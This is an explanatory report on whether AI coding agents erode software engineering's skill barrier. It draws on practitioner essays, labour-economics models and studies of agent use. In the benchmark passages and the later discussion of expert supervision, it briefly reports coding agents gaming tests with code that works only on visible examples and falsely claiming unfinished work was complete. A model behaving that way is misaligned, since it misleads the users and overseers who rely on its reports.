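# Does AI Remove the Skill Barrier in Software Engineering, and What Does Domain Expertise Still Protect?

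## What the skill barrier in software is and why it is disputed

Software engineering is the work of building programs that reliably do what people want. The skill barrier is the training and experience a person needs to build one. Commentators often call it a "moat", the investors' word for whatever keeps competitors away from a business. For decades the barrier was high, which supported programmers' pay and meant that a bookkeeper or a nurse with a good idea for a tool had to persuade somebody else to build it. AI systems can now write much of the code from plain instructions, and people in the trade disagree about how much of the barrier remains.

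Much of the disagreement is about domain expertise, or working knowledge of the field the software serves, such as payroll law, clinical billing or flight control. Some programmers think it is the one thing AI cannot supply, while others think AI will supply it just as it will supply coding skill.

### From a request to a running system

Suppose a firm with a few hundred hourly workers asks for a program to pay them. Somebody first has to write a specification, a statement of what the software must do, including the exceptions, which are most of the work in payroll. A court may order the employer to withhold part of a worker's wages for a debt. Some deductions come off before tax and others after, and a raise may take effect in the middle of a pay period. An engineer then designs the system, deciding what its parts are, where records are stored and what happens if the connection to the bank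 drops halfway through a payment run.

Programmers write code only after that, and they usually return to the specification many times, because turning a rule into code tends to expose cases nobody had thought about. Testers run the program on ordinary cases with known answers and on odd ones. Release means installing it on the machines staff will use, along with the old records and the right permissions for each user. Maintenance lasts as long as the firm keeps the program, since tax tables change and banks alter their systems. Verification, the work of checking that software does what it should, happens at every stage. In regulated industries, the word also covers the documented evidence of the check.

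A diligent beginner can learn to write small programs within months, but learning to design a system that many people can use at once, and to find out why it has failed, took years. *LLMs are eroding my software engineering career* (2026), by an anonymous payments engineer, gives examples from a ten-year career, such as making sure that a repeated request does not charge a customer twice, or tracing a fault that appears only when two operations collide. Engineers learned these skills mostly by working on live systems and breaking them. More textbooks would not have sped that up much, so the supply of capable engineers was slow to follow demand.

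Learning to specify software also took years, but people spent those years working in another field, such as payroll or freight. Engineers learned what they needed to know about the field from the people who worked in it, often while writing the code.

### From autocomplete to coding agents

The first widely used AI tools for programmers suggested the rest of a line as the programmer typed. Chatbots came next, and programmers copied code from the chat window into their projects. Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, describes giving up that routine in early 2025 for a coding agent, an AI system that reads a project, writes and edits code, runs it and corrects its own errors over many steps. The agent's language model produces text, which the surrounding software turns into commands and changes to files. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million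 code repositories, dates Cognition's announcement of its agent Devin to March 2024, Anthropic's preview of Claude Code to February 2025, Google's opening of Jules to the public to May 2025, and the general release of GitHub's Copilot agent to September 2025. Böckeler (2026), in *State of Play*, a talk at a London software conference, describes the same shift and argues that senior developers increasingly work on the constraints and safety nets around the agents.

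Some professionals no longer write code by hand. Russo (2026), an engineering lead at the video company HeyGen, reports in *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever* not having written any by hand for at least a year, but still reads the changes and checks the result.

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds about half the time. In March, Cotra, who works at METR, put the figure at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for the version released two and a half months later (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The confidence interval on the second number ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart. In November, *AI R&D-relevant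 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. When asked to design new evaluations for METR's own researchers, the models produced none that the staff considered useful.

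Results on messier work are much lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with OpenAI's and Google's records of internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) tested agents on unpublished company code, including billing and tax calculation, and the best agent succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. That benchmark has only ten tasks, so the figure could easily change.

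The SWE-CoWork benchmark shows more clearly where the difficulty lies. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests*, reports that it puts an agent into a simulated software company where 26 simulated colleagues each hold some of the requirements, some of which conflict. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests of whether a change worked, but fully completed fewer than 8% of their 101 assignments. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, found something similar when they asked coding agents to build other agents from a plain-language requirement. None came close to delivering what was asked. Typical failures were code that worked only on the examples the agents could see and unsupported claims that the work was complete. A person who could not tell a finished program from one that only looked finished would not have noticed these failures.

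### Brethorst's essay

Aaron Brethorst's essay *Domain Expertise Has Always Been the Real Moat* (May 2026) centres on that person. The essay draws on both payroll and transit, and Ecosyste.ms' *Contributors* lists Brethorst as a contributor to OneBusAway, open-source software for live transit information.

Brethorst claims that writing code was never the hard part of software. An engineer building a payroll system first had to understand payroll, then express that understanding in code. An AI agent can produce the system without anyone having learned how payroll works, so the main constraint is no longer building the system but judging whether it is correct.

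The essay illustrates this with two kinds of people. The first knows the field but cannot read an error message, such as an actuary, or a trucking dispatcher who can see at once that no driver could legally work a scheduled shift. Brethorst writes that such people are "startlingly effective" with an agent, because it supplies the technical skill they lacked. The second is a strong engineer who has never worked in the field. In clinical coding, the translation of patient records into billing codes, this engineer can keep the system fast and stable. But the engineer will not notice if the agent writes a billing rule that runs and passes every test the engineer thought of, yet is wrong.

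Before agents, engineers had an advantage over domain experts such as dispatchers. An engineer could slowly learn a field by shadowing its experts and making mistakes, but a dispatcher was never going to spend years learning to build reliable software. Brethorst thinks agents have reversed this, and that the most valuable person is now one who can check both the code and the answers. Brethorst advises experienced engineers to pick an industry and learn it as thoroughly as they once learned a programming language.

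Others have reached the same view by different arguments. In *What Happens to Domain Expertise as AI Expands Across Domains?*, Jarrahi (2026) argues that AI has made knowledge easier to produce but not easier to understand and verify. In *LLMs reward expertise*, Goedecke (2026) calls knowledge of the subject the most important skill in prompting, and illustrates this with a conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and ChatGPT. Tao writes short messages, objects when something looks more complicated than it should, and almost never follows the model's suggestions about where to go next. Copying this style would not help someone who didn't know the mathematics.

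All of this is observation by practitioners. Brethorst's dispatcher is a type, and the essay gives no count of dispatchers who have built anything.

### The replies

The most practical objection is that recognising a wrong answer differs from stating the rule that would prevent it. If a dispatcher spots an illegal shift and tells the agent to fix it, the agent will probably correct that shift but may not correct the underlying rule. Correcting the rule requires specification, a skill engineers practise in their jobs. Somebody has to think of the driver who crosses a time zone, or the one whose rest break falls across midnight, and then choose tests that would catch a failure.

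Codified knowledge is written down in textbooks, standards and manuals. Tacit knowledge is gained by practice, and its holder may be unable to state it in full. Brethorst treats the expert's tacit knowledge as an advantage. It does help the expert recognize a bad schedule on seeing one, but it helps much less when the expert has to write instructions for an agent.

Engineers also object that software is itself a domain with its own tacit knowledge. Goedecke applies the argument about Tao to software too, saying that an engineer who knows a codebase well can push a model much harder than a newcomer can. The dispatcher can judge the schedule but can't spot the missing permission check that lets any driver read everyone else's records. In Salesforce's *AI Broke Your Job Title 'Moat.' What Happens Now?*, a designer describes building a search tool for the company's library of more than 1,700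 icons with AI help and without becoming an engineer. The tool is in use, but the designer still needed engineers for performance tuning and secure hosting, neither of which is easy to judge from search results.

A more radical reply is that nobody has shown that domain expertise withstands AI. The designer at Salesforce, which sells AI products, expects models to match human experts field by field but gives no dates. The payments engineer's account is harder to dismiss, because this engineer did what Brethorst recommends, spending years specialising in finance and payments, and was hired partly for that expertise. Then a manager asked for more AI use in the design documents, and the engineer found that models could connect the trade-offs that had taken years to learn. Models then improved at debugging. The engineer estimates that an earlier model solved perhaps 60% of the bugs it was given,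 and by mid-2026 put the figure at 90%. The employer used to advertise for engineers by area, but now advertises for a "Software Engineer" and assigns the team after the offer.

Herlein (2026), in *Your Career Isn't Eroding*, answered that the knowledge now available by prompt is textbook knowledge, which was always easy to get. Herlein places the value in local, unwritten knowledge, such as which payment partner really honours its safeguards against double charging, or which of two equivalent designs the compliance team will refuse. Herlein admits to inventing the examples, and not all of them are tacit. What the compliance team will refuse is tacit, but a guarantee buried in a 2019 contract, another of the examples, is already written down, and an agent could read it if given the contract. The payments engineer's agents had improved partly because the company connected them to its own error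 logs. So some of what looks like tacit knowledge is only private, and a firm can give it to an agent whenever it likes. Neither essay has the evidence to show how much would be left after that.

### The offshore precedent

For decades, companies in rich countries have been able to get cheap code by hiring programmers in India and elsewhere at a fraction of local rates, and the software industry has kept growing. *Don't call it a moat* (2026), an investor's newsletter, reports that a founder asked the investor why offshoring had not already destroyed the industry if cheap code was going to.

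The newsletter replies that offshoring never removed the bottleneck. It was costly to manage, often produced poor results, and did little for the most talented engineers. Agents, the newsletter argues, are far cheaper and faster at roughly the same quality, and they make those engineers more productive as well. It gives no figures for any of these claims. *The GPU Is the New Bangalore* sees more continuity between offshoring and agents. Firms that did well offshore wrote detailed specifications, split the work into pieces small enough to review, and read the code that came back. Working with agents takes the same discipline. The essay adds that engineers used to come to understand a problem while writing the code, and now they have to do that work separately or go without the understanding, a difficulty that fits Brethorst's account.

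The offshoring precedent shows that software companies can survive a fall in the price of writing code, but it is a weaker guide to what happens outside them. An offshore contract needed a budget, a manager and weeks of correspondence, so no dispatcher would have commissioned one to fix a minor scheduling problem. An agent is cheap enough for that, so we can infer little from offshoring about what people will build when they can do it themselves in an afternoon.

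### Three separate claims

Arguments about the barrier often conflate three claims that could each be true without the others: that coding skill loses value, that programmers lose jobs, and that software companies lose customers.

Coding skill loses value if employers pay a smaller premium for people who can turn a clear idea into working code. Brethorst claims little more than this. The number of programming jobs depends instead on how much more software people want once it is cheaper. If firms commission three times as much, employment could rise even as the premium for the skill shrinks. The payments engineer moves from a claim about skill to one about jobs by saying that demand is drying up, but the evidence is thin: former colleagues are still looking for work after a layoff that the company said was unrelated to AI.

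Software companies lose customers who would rather build and maintain their own tools. This could even create programming jobs at those customers. *Don't call it a moat* predicts trouble for companies that sell only application software, because writing it well was their whole business and more people can now do it. It doesn't predict the same trouble for companies that something besides code protects from rivals. Its example is Google Search, which the author considers badly run but still protected by its data, brand and size.

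## How automating a task changes the value of the skill behind it

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A programmer's bundle includes finding out what the payroll office wants, writing the code, tracing faults, reviewing colleagues' changes and deciding when a release is safe. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology sorts such work into deciding, executing and delivering, and argues that AI compresses only the executing. If that is right, AI takes some tasks out of the bundle, and the effect on programmers' pay depends on which tasks are left.

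### Easy tasks and expert tasks

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) begins with two office jobs that computers changed. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, and inventory clerks checked stock and computed prices. Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' average real pay in the US rose from $13.07 an hour to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks' pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million. Most theories of automation would predict similar outcomes for the two jobs, because both were full of routine work that software could do.

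Autor and Thompson, both at MIT, explain the difference between accounting clerks and stockroom workers by the tasks that remained after automation. Software took over the accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left the problems that needed training, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did earned more. In the stockroom, software took over tracking and pricing, which had been the hard part, and left counting and shelving. Almost anyone could do that work, and many more people took it up.

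They model workers as able to do every task at or below their level of expertise and none above it. They also assume that employers can't split up a job, so each worker must be able to do every task in it that a machine doesn't do. Entry to the job therefore depends on the hardest task still left to people, even if that task takes only an hour a week.

Automation takes over a job's easiest tasks first. Until it reaches the hardest task, it raises pay, because workers get more done and the hardest task still keeps others out. Once that task is automated too, anyone can do what remains, so newcomers enter and pay drops at once to the level of unskilled work.

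So in the model, pay keeps rising until just before it collapses, and rising pay for senior engineers would be weak evidence that their skill is safe. The drop is sudden partly because the model is simplified, and a real occupation would probably decline more gradually.

Autor and Thompson tested the theory on 303 US occupations. They measured a task's expertise by how rare and specialised the words in its official description were. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by about 18% and employment tended to fall. Losing tasks in itself tended to reduce employment, but employment rose where automation removed the expert tasks, because the lower barrier let more people in. The word measure tends to understate expertise in technical jobs like software development, because their descriptions often combine ordinary words such as "analyze", "test"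 and "develop".

### Both cases for a programmer

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) applies the theory to software engineers and predicts opposite effects on pay for senior and junior engineers. For senior engineers, AI takes over the relatively easy tasks, such as writing boilerplate code, looking up syntax and routine debugging. They spend more time on design and hard problems, and their pay probably rises. For junior engineers, writing working code was the expert task. Once AI does it, entry-level pay should fall, and people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill should enter the field.

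In the payroll program described earlier, the height of the skill barrier depends on which tasks an agent can do. If the agent writes all the code but somebody still has to judge the design and work out why a payment run failed halfway, the barrier is as high as before, because the hardest task remains. If the agent can also do the design and the diagnosis, the remaining work is saying what the program must do and noticing a wrong payslip, which a payroll manager can do. The claim that the barrier is gone assumes that this second case applies to the whole job, which Autor and Thompson expect only for juniors.

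Brethorst's position requires two ladders of expertise, one for programming and one for knowledge of the field, because on a single ladder either the dispatcher or the engineer would be able to do everything the other can. With two ladders, automating the programming tasks would lower the pay of people whose only expertise was programming, while the need for knowledge of the field would still keep outsiders out. Domain experts would not necessarily become rich. If there are plenty of payroll managers for the amount of payroll software anyone wants, their knowledge will not earn them much extra for building it.

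The model also leaves out much of how people move between jobs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that task models compare the economy before and after a change, skip the transition, and usually assume that displaced workers find other work without friction. It adds that occupational licensing can set the level of expertise a job requires, so a rule could keep the skill barrier in place after the technical reason for it is gone. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes another problem that Demirer and colleagues raised: tasks come in sequences, and AI tends to take over runs of adjacent steps. A coding task between two decisions that only a person can make may be harder to automate than the same task in a long run of automatable steps.

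Early evidence on AI supports the theory's predictions about wages better than its predictions about employment. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job postings in 39 countries, which found that wages grew slightly faster than expected in jobs whose lower-skill tasks AI could do, over the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. *AI Exposure Scores* reports, also from postings in 39 countries, that automation which lowers the expertise a job needs predicts stagnant wages and job losses. The wage results match Autor and Thompson's theory, but the theory predicts that employment should grow in jobs that come to need less expertise. Newcomers may need more time to enter these jobs, or employers may be cutting demand for workers faster than the lower barrier lets people in.

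Automating junior work could also raise the skill barrier later. In the model of *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), novices do an expert's routine work in exchange for access to the expert's tacit knowledge. They have nothing else to offer, because nobody can enforce a promise to share future earnings. If AI does the routine work, fewer novices learn from experts. Autor and Thompson think apprenticeships, residencies and simulators could fill the gap if experts are valuable enough. Without such replacements, there would be fewer senior engineers in ten or fifteen years, and those who remained could charge more.

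### AI that advises and AI that does the work

Most programmers work in teams and take hard problems to somebody more senior. Ide and Talamàs (2025) model this arrangement in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. Each person's knowledge is a number between 0 and 1, equal to the share of problems that person can solve alone. "Workers" take on jobs as they come and pass the problems they can't solve to "solvers", who spend all their time on these requests. Every request takes the same amount of the solver's time, even if the solver doesn't know the answer.

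Suppose answering a request for help takes half as long as doing a whole job. A worker who can solve half of all problems passes the other half to a solver, which takes up a quarter of the solver's time, so one solver can support four such workers. If the solver can handle 90% of problems, the four workers complete 3.6 jobs on average with the solver's help. If all five people worked alone, they would complete 2.9.

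Ide and Talamàs model AI as a very large supply of identical agents with a fixed level of knowledge. They compare an AI that can only advise with an autonomous one that can also do the jobs itself.

AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable workers most. It answers their questions without competing for their work, and its price falls to zero because it has no other use. Autonomous AI costs more because it could earn money working on its own. It helps the most knowledgeable workers most, because they can supervise many agents cheaply. The least knowledgeable also gain if the AI is good enough, but they lose if it is weak, because it takes over routine work and draws the best problem solvers away to supervise it.

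The sizes are easier to see with numbers. In one of the paper's illustrations, knowledge is spread evenly across the population, a request takes half as long as a job, and the AI can solve 85% of problems. Counting a completed job as 1, the paper's wage formulas give these results:

| Person's knowledge | Wage before AI | Wage with autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (solves nothing alone) | 0.36 | 0.43 |
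| 0.85 (same as the AI) | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1 (solves everything) | 1.58 | 2.00 |

If the same AI could only advise, the person with no knowledge would earn 0.85, twice as much as with the autonomous version, but total output would be lower because much of the computing power would go unused. With autonomous AI, the person whose knowledge the AI exactly matches always loses.

Ide and Talamàs give GitHub Copilot, the autocomplete tool, as an example of AI that advises. Coding agents are closer to the autonomous case. They do the worker's part, and an engineer who supervises several of them does the solver's part. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) describes this as delegation, in which the agent does part of the work and the developer specifies and verifies it. In its model, the result is worth nothing to a developer who can't both specify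 the work and verify it. On this reading, agents should mostly benefit people who already know a lot.

Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 developers on GitHub and found that, in the month of their first detectable use of Claude Code, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Developers who had previously used few languages started using two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with a wider range. Perhaps general skill in directing and checking work matters more than knowing the particular language. Quispe and Xu are cautious about attributing the increase to Claude Code, since someone who has just decided to write a program in an unfamiliar language has a good reason to start using an agent that month.

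Agents also break one of Ide and Talamàs's assumptions. In the model, a worker who can't solve a problem knows it and asks for help, but some of the coding agents Wang and colleagues tested claimed to have finished work they hadn't. With the numbers in the table, an expert could support about 13 agents that reliably asked for help, but only two if the expert had to check every job and each check took as long as answering a request. Much of the expert's gain would disappear, and a person who couldn't check the work at all wouldn't know which jobs to trust.

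### How much more software people would buy

Neither theory can be used to predict how many programmers will have work, because both assume plenty of demand. Ide and Talamàs assume there are always more jobs to do than people and AI can take on. In an extension of their model where computing power exceeds the available work, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed. Autor and Thompson assume that when the price of an occupation's output falls, demand for it rises by a larger percentage. They concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because firms had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

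Demand elasticity, *e*, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Suppose AI halves the labour needed for each unit of software, the price also halves, and *e* stays constant. Buyers then want 2^*e* times as much software. With half the labour per unit, employment changes by a factor of 2^*e* ÷ 2, or 2^(*e*−1). Employment falls by about 29% at *e* = 0.5, stays the same at *e* = 1, and grows by about 41% at *e* = 1.5.

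The calculation assumes that competition passes the whole saving on to buyers. Even then, the price falls by a smaller percentage than the labour cost, because software prices also cover sales, support and hosting. If programmers' labour accounts for half of the price, halving that labour cuts the price by only a quarter, and at *e* = 1.5 employment falls by 23% instead of growing. The calculation also assumes that AI halves the labour in a finished product, which is harder than halving the time spent typing code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* estimates an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of only 0.25, meaning that AI is a poor substitute for the human part of the work.

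For higher demand to protect jobs, people must also do the extra work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI can fill vacancies itself. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, even though the simple formula predicts more jobs. Reduced hiring contributes more to this rise than layoffs do. At an elasticity of 4, unemployment rises by only 0.7 points. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in both cases, but at the higher elasticity firms grow enough for people to keep their jobs alongside it.

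Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, objects that the extra work may not go to programmers. The Jevons paradox is that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Schmidt accepts that cheaper code will mean more software, but expects restaurant owners, coaches and teachers to build much of it themselves. They have never employed developers, and Schmidt doesn't expect them to start. Schmidt doesn't say how many such people there are, but if there are many, programmers could lose jobs even if *e* is well above 1 for software.

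There seems to be no good recent estimate of *e* for software. Bessen (2026) comes closest in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, calculating that US software output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, while total output grew by about 9.3% a year. The number of developers has risen because output has grown faster than productivity. The elasticity could be a good deal lower than the ratio of 9.3 to 6.0, which is about 1.5, because growing incomes, smartphones and cloud computing would have raised software sales even at constant prices.

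The value of *e* can also change over time. Bessen gives the example of cloth, which became so much cheaper in the 19th century that textile employment grew for decades despite automation. By the middle of the 20th century, people already had plenty of clothes, and lower prices no longer sold much more cloth. The economist Alex Imas has called for a large national effort to collect data on how demand responds to prices, according to AllMind's *The one piece of data that could actually shed light*. For now, experts disagree about how AI will affect software jobs. CIO Dive reports that when Indeed's research arm consulted more than 120 labour economists, about one in five named software development as the role most likely to lose jobs to AI, while 13 expected it to gain them.

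### What the data could show

These theories make different predictions, and pay and employment together can separate some of them:

| What AI does | Pay | Entry | Number of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the easy tasks | Rises | Fewer people qualify | Falls relative to other jobs |
| Takes the expert tasks | Falls | People without the old training come in | Rises |
| Only advises | Rises most for the least knowledgeable | Novices can take on harder work | No prediction; the model assumes full employment |
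| Works on its own, but weakly | Rises at the top, falls at the bottom | Novices get weaker support | No prediction; the model assumes full employment |
| Cuts prices where *e* is above 1 | Tends to rise | Employers recruit more | Rises |
| Cuts prices where *e* is below 1 | Tends to fall | Employers recruit less | Falls |

When pay and employment move in opposite directions, the cause is more likely to be a change in who qualifies for the job than a change in how much work employers want done. The reverse is true when they move together. These changes can happen at the same time, and Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, note that their estimates capture only the net effect of more software production, reshuffled tasks and higher productivity. They find that hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40% at firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, while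 hiring of experienced engineers held steady. This seems inconsistent with a large influx of newcomers into junior jobs.

Entry is the hardest of the three to observe, because a dispatcher who builds a scheduling tool is still a dispatcher in the employment statistics. If thousands of dispatchers built such tools, the barrier would have fallen for them, but the official number of programmers would not change.

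## Who succeeds with coding agents

When dispatchers build their own tools with a coding agent, the company that runs the agent has a record of it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It compares users by occupation and by how well they seem to understand the task, so it bears directly on Brethorst's claim that people who know a field can now build software for it.

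### How Anthropic rated the sessions

A Claude model read and rated each transcript, and Anthropic's researchers saw only totals across many users. They left out automated runs and use through other companies' code editors, so in each session a person gives instructions and the agent works on them.

The model could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, using clues such as file names, vocabulary and documents like legal filings. The researchers told it not to treat coding as evidence of a programming job, so a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer.

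The model also rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to check, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner on this scale. An accountant who has never used Python can be an expert, by telling the agent which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catching the month-end case it gets wrong.

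A session counted as a "verified success" only if the model rated the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests, a saved code change that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. Only about a third of experts' sessions met this standard, so sessions that missed it did not necessarily fail.

### Occupation mattered little, expertise more

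In sessions that changed at least one line of code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. On a looser measure that includes partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than the software group. Anthropic suggests that skill in directing people may carry over to directing an agent, or that managers are more likely to confirm when they get what they asked for. Both groups improved over the seven months, and the five-point gap between them stayed the same.

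Differences by expertise were larger:

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

"Trouble" means errors, failed tests, repeated attempts at the same thing or complaints from the user. The researchers adjusted these rates to compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, by users with the same broad type of job. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. A payroll manager, for example, would need a working grasp of payroll, but being the best in the profession would add little.

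Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions by the agent and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice prompt. Much of that difference comes from what experts work on and which models they use. With those held constant, each step up the expertise scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output, far less than the raw gap.

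People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Anthropic concludes that success depends more on knowing a domain well than on being able to write code.

### Expertise in what?

The small gap between occupations is weak evidence that coding skill no longer matters. Lawyers who choose to use a coding agent are not typical lawyers, and many scientists and financial analysts have written code for years without holding a software job. The 34% and 29% shares are also not adjusted for task difficulty, so a lawyer's clause checker counts the same as an engineer's change to a live payment system. Looking only at sessions that produced code also leaves out people who gave up before getting any, which novices do more often than others.

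The expertise results have a different weakness: the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user who asks the agent to run tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they also provide the evidence needed for verified success. Part of the gap between 15% and 28–33% may therefore exist only because experts leave better records. A session that goes badly can also make the user look like a novice, because the agent has more to correct.

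The gap between novices and more experienced users also appears on the looser measure, which depends less on records. Novices fell short of even partial success in 23% of sessions, compared with 8–9% for intermediate users and above. Record-keeping is therefore a less convincing explanation for the gap, but the looser measure relies entirely on a model's assessment of how the session went.

Anthropic could not see whether anyone went on to use the code. A billing rule that was wrong but passed its tests would count as a verified success, which is the failure Brethorst worries about. Anthropic acknowledges this limit. It also sells Claude Code and benefits from the message that people in any profession can use it.

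The most serious problem for Brethorst's argument is that the scale may count knowledge of the code as expertise, even without knowledge of the field. The researchers illustrate the expert rating with a session whose user showed deep knowledge of a codebase and its technical environment. An engineer who knows a payroll program's code thoroughly but knows nothing about payroll could therefore rate as an expert. The result is equally consistent with Brethorst's view and with Goedecke's, which is that knowing the codebase is what counts. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to rate each user's knowledge of the field and of software separately, then compare dispatchers who know nothing about software with engineers who know nothing about freight.

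Some smaller studies measure software knowledge separately. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, 2026) tested 100 students on "vibe coding", or building a program by describing it and reacting to how it behaves, without editing the code. Students with stronger writing skills did better, as did those with stronger computer science skills. Computer science achievement still predicted performance after adjusting for general cognitive ability. Knowing how software works seems to help even people who don't edit the code, though the study did not measure knowledge of a field such as payroll.

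The survey *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) suggests why. Compared with professionals and novice programmers, people who weren't developers left more of the work to the AI, gave it less context, and reported more confusion when checking the result.

Knowing the particular project seems to matter among programmers too. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 9,427 code changes that agents had proposed to open-source projects by August 2025. Developers who had contributed little to a project were more likely than its main contributors to accept an agent's change without running the automated checks.

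Cao and Bhatia (2025), in *Vibecoding and Digital Entrepreneurship*, studied whether products attracted users, which the session records don't show. They examined launches on Product Hunt, a website for new digital products, and sorted the products by how much of the development AI could do. Where AI could do all of it, more people launched a first product, but visits to the additional products' websites fell to zero within a year. Where AI could do only part, the number of viable new ventures rose by 11%. Founders with a scientific or technical education or work history accounted for the whole increase.

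This doesn't show that the other founders built bad software. A product that AI can build entirely is hard to sell, because customers can build it too. The dispatcher's scheduling tool doesn't need customers, so it could be useful to its maker and still count as a failure by this measure.

### Programmers working in unfamiliar languages

Programmers who take on a new language are an intermediate case, since they know how software works but lack one specific skill. Quispe and Xu's GitHub study found that the number of languages developers used jumped when they adopted Claude Code. Their explanation is that a project is worth doing only if its value exceeds some minimum, which is higher in a language the developer doesn't know. Autocomplete barely lowers that minimum, because the developer still has to understand the suggestions. An agent can lower it by doing part of the work, so some projects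 that weren't worth doing before become worthwhile.

Leaving out risk, the fall in the minimum is

λ(*az* − *sμ*) − *κ* − *r*

Here *λ* is the share of the work the developer hands over, *a* is the developer's general ability to specify and check software, and *z* is the agent's competence. *sμ* is what the developer could expect to produce alone, *κ* is the cost of checking, and *r* is the cost of running the agent. Multiplying *a* by *z* builds in the assumption that an agent's work is worth nothing to someone who can't specify and check it, so the data can't prove that assumption.

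In the month of adoption, developers started about 1.2 more new languages than expected, compared with a usual rate of 0.3 a month. The total number of languages in use was still 1.2 higher a month later and 0.7 higher after two months, then drifted back towards its old level. The commit, or saved code change, used to date adoption could have accounted for the initial rise, so Quispe and Xu removed the languages in that commit from every month. There was still an initial rise of 1.6, and one of 1.7 when they removed every commit labelled as co-written with Claude.

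Those checks don't rule out that developers started a new project first and then adopted the agent. In the month they adopted it, they made about 35 more commits than their usual 11, which looks like the start of a burst of work. The sample includes only people who made at least five commits with Claude, so it leaves out anyone who tried the agent and quickly gave up. The study also counts the files people changed without testing whether the code worked.

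Quispe and Xu note that they measure what developers can deliver with an agent, which may be far more than they could write unaided. Everyone in the sample had a history of writing code, so the study supports the idea that agents lower barriers between programming languages but provides little evidence about people new to programming.

### Randomised trials with programmers

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so the results aren't skewed by who chooses to use it. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such trial with published results, which combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. It tested an early version of GitHub Copilot that only suggested code completions. Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26% (standard error 10.3 percentage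 points, 95% confidence interval about 6% to 46%).

Less experienced developers gained more in trials of Copilot. The summary *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity* reports that output rose by 27–39% for developers who had joined their company recently and by 8–13% for those who had been there longer. Junior developers gained 21–40% and senior ones 7–16%. Ide and Talamàs predict this pattern for AI that only gives advice, as Copilot did at the time, but they predict the opposite for AI that does the work itself. The trials are therefore a poor guide to who gains from agents.

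METR's 2025 trial pointed the other way for experienced people. It recruited seasoned open-source developers to work on their own projects and decided at random, task by task, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. That result describes the tools of February to June 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who had a median of ten years' experience, and METR (2026) reported very different estimates:

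| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

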